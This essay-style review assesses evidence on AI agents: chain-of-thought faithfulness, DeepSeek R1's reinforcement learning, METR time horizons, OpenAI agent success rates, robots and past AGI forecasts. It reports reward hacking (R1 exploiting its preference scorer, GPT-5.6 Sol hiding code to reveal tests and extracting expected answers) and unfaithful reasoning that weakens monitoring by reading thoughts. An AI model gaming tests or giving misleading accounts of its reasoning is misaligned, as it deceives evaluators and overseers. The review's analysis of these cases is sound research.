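The problem also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" Models that answered yes to both sometimes gave a different argument for each answer, which suggests that they settled on "yes" first. Models trained to reason did better, though not perfectly.

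Reasoning that leaves out a cue may still have helped the model reach its answer. A more direct test of whether it helped is to cut the chain short and see whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses this test, and also checks whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure either property, and that training should target both directly.

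The argument from faces depends on generated thoughts improving what a system does, and they clearly can, even if they poorly explain how the system does it. Poor explanations are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to supervise an agent by reading its thoughts. In the BabyAI maze, Hu and Clune could stop almost all forbidden actions by halting the agent when it announced one. Their agent had learned to state its plans from the solver's sentences, which always stated them, but a reward for correct answers does not teach a system to do this.

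### How far rewarded reasoning spreads

Of the three readings, the one that adds reinforcement learning to imitation best fits this evidence. R1-Zero's base model learned from text and used no weights from an image model. The first usable chains of thought came from recipe transfer, and rewards then made them reliable and, in favourable conditions, extended them.

Rewards might also take models beyond what imitation allows. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi points out that AI relies heavily on data made by people, so progress could stall within the human range. Abram, his opponent in the debate, agrees that human data limits a model trained only to predict it. He argues that training on people's preferences raises the limit to whatever people can recognise as better, and that automatic checking raises it again because a program can confirm an answer that no person found.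 Abram thinks such models might eventually work out everything that follows from existing knowledge. Tsvi doubts that they could form new concepts independently, as children do when they learn what a chair is before they learn the word.

However, the third reading also holds only if enough tasks have usable rewards and skill gained on them spreads to others. DeepSeek's results on the second point are mixed. The round of reinforcement learning that raised R1's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% also raised its score on one programming benchmark from 6.7% to 25.6%. Of its scores on two tests of general helpfulness, one rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both improved greatly after DeepSeek added training aimed at general helpfulness.

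The first assumption is even weaker. No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer. It used that model's scores as rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps R1 began to exploit the scorer's flaws, as Soares would have expected. Even in software engineering, where tests exist, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning because each attempt took too long to evaluate. R1 was not much better at software engineering than the company's ordinary model. Cotra's concept of an effective horizon predicts this kind of difficulty.

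## Deployed agents and the record of forecasts

DeepSeek-R1 was weak at software engineering in early 2025, but by the end of 2026 AI agents were used mainly for it. A typical agent is a language model in a loop. It issues a command to a computer, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it decides the job is finished. These systems are the closest so far to the general agent expected from the argument from faces, and companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real work.

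### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The results vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, 35% of jobs launching one, and 25% of jobs writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. All of this is computer work at a single AI company, so it covers only part of what "general" usually means.

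OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely.

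People were credited with every central idea in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Measuring agents by the length of the job

The best-known measure of agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may finish those tasks much sooner than a person would.

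METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When announcing the paper, METR said it chose to measure length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. The theory of behaviour cloning predicts this weakness.

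| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The first five figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5's three hours is the last reasonably firm figure. Even so, the horizon grew about 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, far too much for measurement error to explain.

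A 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent that works alone. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% reliability and seven seconds at 99%. The curve is least trustworthy at its ends, so the seven seconds shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes reliability his main objection to the chart and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

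The two measurements also give a rough test of LeCun's formula. If every minute of work carried the same chance of a fatal error, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and would complete 25% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, and the fitted curve gives a 40% success rate at double the 50% horizon. Success begins to fall earlier than the formula predicts, then falls more slowly. One would expect this pattern if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, or if agents repair some of their mistakes.

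### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to limit the estimate from above. Only five of the 228 tasks had human times of 16 hours or more. These times are also uncertain. In METR's January 2026 update, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had a measured human time, and the rest were estimated.

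GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, it exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts, and METR considers none of the resulting figures reliable. These are mild examples of what Soares expected, which was that systems that search hard for a high score would find flaws in the scoring.

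By September METR was using other tests, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

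Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates the best test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

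### The gap between tests and work

Real tasks differ from METR's in several ways that probably matter. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every METR task, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart would be 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

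Much of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular field might work up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, most plausibly because benchmark tasks have answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The third reading of the argument depends on skill gained on these tasks transferring to others, and judging by these figures, a substantial part of it seems to be lost in the transfer.

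Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so agents are improving quickly at real work as well as on the benchmark. If Naam's title means that the charts show nothing useful, he goes too far. But agents started at a much lower level on real work than the benchmark suggests, and Naam finds that growth at 80% reliability is far slower than in the forecasts based on the benchmark.

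### An agent is more than its model

The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what information it keeps. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how much the harness can matter. It puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games, while the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out.

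In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can take in at once. A long game produces more history than a model can easily use, so software that keeps the right parts available helps. Gato had a cruder version of this problem in 2022, when most of a demonstration didn't fit into its memory.

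Today's leading agents began as generators of text, usually trained on images as well. Companies then trained them by reinforcement learning and gave them tools and harnesses. This makes the argument from faces hard to assess, because it is unclear how much scaling itself achieved. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools, including programs that run and check code, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support his view. But the best models available in March scored almost nothing on the same test, so a harness evidently needs a capable model.

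To separate the contributions, engineers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same reinforcement learning and run them in the same harness. No company has published such an experiment at the scale of its leading agents. The record shows that the whole combination works for many long software tasks, which supports the third reading. It doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough, and it provides very little evidence about transferring weights learned from pictures, because none of these agents started as an image generator.

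### Agents with bodies

Robots are much further behind. The general-purpose robot policies with published results still work on tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. NVIDIA's DreamZero, for example, finished fewer than a quarter of its one-armed attempts at unfamiliar tasks. In a loose comparison with METR's figures, a robot facing an unfamiliar job might have a 50% horizon of about half a minute, the same as GPT-3.5 in 2022. Robots trained for one task do far better. Generalist AI claims 99% reliability for GEN-1 on some jobs, though outside researchers haven't confirmed this.

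The shortage of recorded action explains part of the difference. Checking results is also harder for robots, because a program can test a piece of code thousands of times in the time it takes a robot to fold one shirt, and the shirt has to be unfolded before the next attempt. Levine, in his interview with Patel, said that a robot's mistakes can be easier to notice. A badly folded shirt is obvious, and the robot can try again, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. He added that people working beside a robot have good reason to correct it. His company had found that its model, once good enough, could learn from spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink" as well as from recorded movements.

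This advantage helps only once robots are good enough for people to want them around. Coding agents have been good enough for some time, and their users constantly supply tasks and corrections.

### Forecasts made in 2020 and 2022

In 2020, Branwen suggested that GPT-3 might start a race to build the backbone of a general agent. That suggestion has held up well, although text and code contributed far more to the resulting agents than robot data did.

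Branwen's more detailed forecasts for the following two years, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), had mixed results. He wrote that reinforcement-learning agents might turn overnight into "off-the-shelf general-purpose agents you can finetune on your task". Useful general-purpose agents did arrive, but later than he forecast. In mid-2024 the best agents still managed only tasks of a few minutes. The useful ones that followed came from language models, whereas Branwen had expected them to come from a larger Gato that could control robots, write code, draw pictures and fill in web forms. By his account, that line of research ended when Google merged its AI laboratories and told DeepMind to build a rival to ChatGPT.

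Branwen also expected companies with good agents to keep them for themselves, since they could "sell employees" instead of tokens. OpenAI now sells access to its agents by the token. Another of his forecasts was that large companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after he wrote this, and he later called this forecast his most important mistake.

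He predicted, "Video generation is the next modality that will fall," and it did, if convincing clips are the standard. He was less accurate in calling video "morally" solved, with only engineering and scaling left, because generators such as Veo 3, which arrived three years later, still make basic mistakes in physics. He expected "no major progress in self-driving cars" even if robotics took off, but roughly the reverse happened. By 2025, self-driving cars were carrying passengers, while general-purpose robots were mostly still in laboratories.

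Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher, came closest to making the argument from faces as a forecast. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, pointed out that OpenAI had used large transformers for text, images and music separately, and asked "why not try doing so on all three simultaneously?" It didn't matter to him that the image and music models were worse than specialised ones, because one architecture had done reasonably well on very different data. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, at least 95% of it, and moved his dates forward:

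| Chance of AGI | Irpan's forecast in 2015 | Irpan's forecast in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

None of these dates has arrived, but some of his supporting claims can be checked. He said he wouldn't be surprised if better versions of GPT-3 became "critical productivity boosters for nuts-and-bolts programming", and they have. He was too cautious when he guessed that debugging would probably remain a human job and that giving GPT-3 intent or agency would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". Giving models agency took about four years, and DeepSeek described a training procedure for it in five steps.

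Irpan's main doubt about his own argument, that unlabelled learning "could be way harder for anything outside of language", has come to look more justified. Language models became general well before video models did, and Levine later built a theory around that difference. Irpan also estimated that progress towards AGI was 65% computation and 35% algorithms, though he admitted this was a simplification. The record of deployed agents can't confirm his estimate, because computation and algorithms advanced at the same time.

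### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, Patel's Skeptic had strong evidence from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in published software. GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The Believer made the best prediction in the debate, that training with rewards would raise the success rate: "Soon your 1/100 success rate becomes 10/100, then 90/100." By February 2026, OpenAI considered even a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench no longer useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

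The Skeptic predicted that companies would "run out of high quality language data next year", meaning 2024. Whether or not they did, horizons kept growing through 2025 and 2026. But the Skeptic had also said that only synthetic data or a model's own practice could get around a shortage of text, and much of the later improvement did come from rewarded practice. So the Believer was right that progress would continue, though it is less clear that extending the old scaling curves alone would have produced it. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

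LeCun's position is harder to score because it has no date. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His older argument that long outputs almost always go wrong has held up poorly, now that agents complete software tasks lasting many hours. His broader claim has not been refuted, partly because today's agents are no longer plain language models and partly because human-level intelligence, as he uses the term, includes understanding the physical world. It would count strongly against his claim if a system built mainly on language learned to handle unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a person does.

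Levine gave Patel two forecasts in 2025. The first was for a robot doing something useful "for real, for real people that want it done". He hoped this would take "one or two" years but said it was hard to know. A year later, company claims about folding and packing suggest that the forecast may come true for narrow jobs. The second was for robots that can run a household. When Patel pressed him to name a year, he said "I think five is a good median", which means 2030. He imagined telling a robot once when to serve dinner and do the laundry, then leaving it to work for six months or a year. Current robots are far from this, so the forecast depends on very rapid improvement, like that of coding agents, which began by completing single functions.

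### What forecasters still disagree about

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay AGI under this definition, and agents that succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another are likely to fall short in several. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

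The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, focuses on a much narrower milestone: an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineers, while working faster than they do and cheaply. It expects this to speed up the research needed to reach other milestones. According to Naam, agents in the original scenario would by now complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The latest reported figure is about a working week, well short of months even on METR's own scale. The project has since revised its forecasts.

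However, the scenario may have underestimated the speed of research itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The estimate has an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the published report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

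Both findings could be right. A researcher who directs several agents at once can work much faster even if each agent handles only short tasks and often fails, so AI could speed up AI research considerably before any single agent can do a researcher's job. That speedup would matter a great deal to the AI Futures Project, but it wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Irpan's definition covers economically valuable work, which he takes to include building houses and caring for patients, so a system that automated every office job could still fall short of it.
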